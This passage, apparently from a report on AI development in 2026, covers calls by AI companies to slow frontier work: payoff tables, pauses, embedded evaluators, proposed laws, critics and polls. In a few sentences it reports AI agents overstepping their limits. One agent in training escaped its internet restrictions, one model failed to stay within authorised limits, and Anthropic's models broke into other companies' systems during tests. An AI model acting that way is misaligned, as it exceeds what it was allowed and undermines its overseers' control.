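3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

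Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access without waiting for its rivals, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman called this a great idea and promised that OpenAI would "do the same". He agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said it had been a primary topic of recent discussions at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In July, OpenAI had written that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to control the pace.

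Musk also agreed, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### Why each company waits for the others

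Almost all these requests depend on other companies slowing down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI's builders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each can slow down or speed up. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

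| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A speeds up** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by speeding up whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 instead of 6.

Now suppose both companies believe that speeding up brings a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves them with nothing. This halves every payoff for speeding up:

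| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **A speeds up** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to slow down if B does, but still prefers to speed up if B speeds up. If *p* is the chance that B slows down, A gets an average of 6*p* from slowing down and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from speeding up. Slowing down is better for A when *p* is above one half.

The companies' preferences change from the first pattern to the second once they put the risk of disaster above 25%. Believing that the goal is near can contribute to this change if they expect powerful AI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes a company's admission that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". But a near goal may also make winning alone more valuable, which works against this change.

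Outside evaluators help in both cases, but in different ways. With the payoffs in the second table, information is enough to change A's choice. A speeds up if it thinks there is a 40% chance that B will slow down, but slows down if an evaluator inside B raises that estimate to 90%.

With the payoffs in the first table, A would speed up even if it were certain that B had slowed down, so a penalty is also needed. Suppose a government fines a company 6 for speeding up. If it catches offenders only 20% of the time, the average fine is 1.2, and speeding up alone still pays 6.8, more than the 6 a company gets when both slow down. If evaluators raise the chance of detection to 90%, the average fine is 5.4 and speeding up alone pays only 2.6. Slowing down is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

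A company's public request for a joint slowdown does not show which payoffs it has in mind, because in both tables two companies do better by slowing down together. If they agreed to slow down and nobody enforced the agreement, a company with the payoffs in the first table would break it, while one with the payoffs in the second would keep it as long as it trusted its rival.

More competitors make trust harder. In the second table, an 80% chance that one rival will slow down is more than enough. If A has four such rivals and needs all of them to slow down, the chance that they all will is only 41%, assuming they decide independently. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei made a similar point in November, when he argued that the rules had to be compulsory because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

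### Pausing alone

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026, each time after something had gone wrong. In August it announced that, after the attack on Hugging Face, it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models. It also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

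These pauses are weak evidence that belief in a near goal causes restraint. A developer that thought human-level AI was fifty years away would also have good reason to stop a training run when an agent escaped from it.

OpenAI's research continued despite the pauses, and in November it relied heavily on AI agents. But the company may not have resumed training its most capable models by then.

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company needed to slow down enough to steer safely through "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". According to Diario TI, he said that no incident had caused the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports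 that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied in January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

Still, Anthropic's own models had broken into the systems of three companies during tests, and Anthropic disclosed another case in September. Amodei also presented the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

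How much the delay sets a company back depends on what its rivals do meanwhile. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. Google did not wait and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

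Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new record-setting model for research on more capable successors, although safety researchers can use the model immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Such a rule delays research little while new models are only slightly more useful than old ones. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor does. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken about 9 days with the new one, so they lose less than 5 days. During a 90-day wait, they lose 30 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, they would lose 81 days during the same 90-day wait. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is speeding up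 its research most, which is when Amodei thinks people need the time.

### Pausing together

A coordinated pause would keep a careful company from falling behind. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, calls for a developer to pause some of its research when its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause similar work while they investigate the problem. An advantage is that developers need to agree only on what counts as failing a test, not on how near human-level AI is.

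If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down at the same time, it could look like collusion under American competition law, as Kommersant's *Politico* explains. *Coordinated Pausing* identifies the same obstacle, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support for this reason.

Governments can also make companies wait without an agreement between the companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings. But these restrictions applied to particular models, and other companies could continue.

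### What had changed by December

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, but their access falls short of the September promise, according to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Zvi thinks it is useful for companies to let evaluators in, but that companies don't treat them fully like employees because they have trade secrets to protect. METR ran into the same problem when Anthropic removed evidence from its published assessment. Evaluators may not need to publish much to support a slowdown. A rival has to know whether Anthropic is keeping to an agreed limit, and a trusted evaluator could confirm that without revealing how Anthropic's models work.

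On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. Amodei welcomed it for recommending steps similar to his own. By November the accord had not produced a common way for companies to report the automation of their research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* described their disclosures that month as voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own measures.

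In late September, the United States and China announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue, with the next exchange planned by November. At the end of September, Amodei applauded the hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline can help the two governments deal with an accident, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

So by December, companies had made the main practical changes on their own. Kommersant reports that Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. This is more convincing than a speech because it delays a chance to raise a lot of money, though it doesn't slow research directly.

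In the November essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a power to block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called for guardrails.

### Objections to a slower pace

Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports that Trump refuses to slow AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. If China is certain to speed up, both payoff tables support his refusal, because a country gains nothing by slowing down alone. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about what China would do and whether anyone could verify it.

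Amodei's answer is to combine a slowdown with tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and with better protection against the theft of models. These measures would make it harder for China to speed up, so the plan relies less on trust. But China might see the plan as an attempt to win the race while asking others to slow down, and become less willing to negotiate.

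Zuckerberg has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported in September that he cited Meta's decision to delay a model called Muse over safety and security concerns. That example supports his view when a flawed model would mainly hurt the company that released it, because the company has its own reason to wait. It is weaker evidence about AI research inside a company, where the developer gets the benefits of speed and other people bear much of the danger.

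Hassabis objects to writing rules before people understand the technology better. "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation," he said in October, according to The Free Press Journal. The newspaper contrasts this with his reported warning in Dublin a week earlier that a serious security incident was likely within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. The two statements are compatible if he wants higher standards but fears badly designed laws. But a government that waits until it fully understands AI may not act until after the incident he warned about.

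Others suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's claim that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating the biggest developers would let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to shut a model down.

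Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, but only until they caught up with the leaders. Whether it favoured those leaders would depend on its details. If one company were four months ahead of another and everyone agreed to progress at half speed, the follower would need eight months to reach the leader's present level. A rule that stopped any model above a fixed level of ability would instead stop the leader first and let the follower close the gap. Amodei prefers this second kind of rule, with an exception for models whose safety has improved enough. The companies with the most safety researchers would qualify for that exception most easily.

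Some critics think he asks for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed halting advanced AI development until a new regulator sets rules, and banning superintelligence. After the November essay, Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found the July statement too mild for a technology that its developers think might destroy civilisation.

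Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a full pause if every relevant country and company joined. Amodei has three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose AI's benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first would no longer apply if everyone stopped. If he would still refuse, Anthropic has reasons besides rivalry to keep building.

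### What researchers prefer

Playtech reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 wanted slower development of the most advanced AI. In the same poll, 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect on humanity, and the two groups may overlap. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, by Sandle (2026), reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development. This higher figure is compatible with the Cybernews result because it includes people who wanted to stop.

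The small Cybernews sample consisted of people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including papers without peer review, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Respondents to AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but that survey took place before the events that changed Amodei's mind.

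The public seems more willing to slow AI development. In a September poll of 1,277 American adults, 55% thought slowing it would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In another September poll, of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Interfax. Most members of the public have no job or shares that depend on AI companies, but they also know less than researchers about what a slowdown would involve.

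The Cybernews answers show that believing AGI is near is not enough to make someone want a slower pace. Two thirds of the respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least a quarter of the sample held that view without choosing a slowdown, though some of them may have wanted development to stop altogether. To find out whether nearness makes people more cautious, researchers would have to compare each person's expected date with the pace they prefer, then ask the same people again when their expected dates change.
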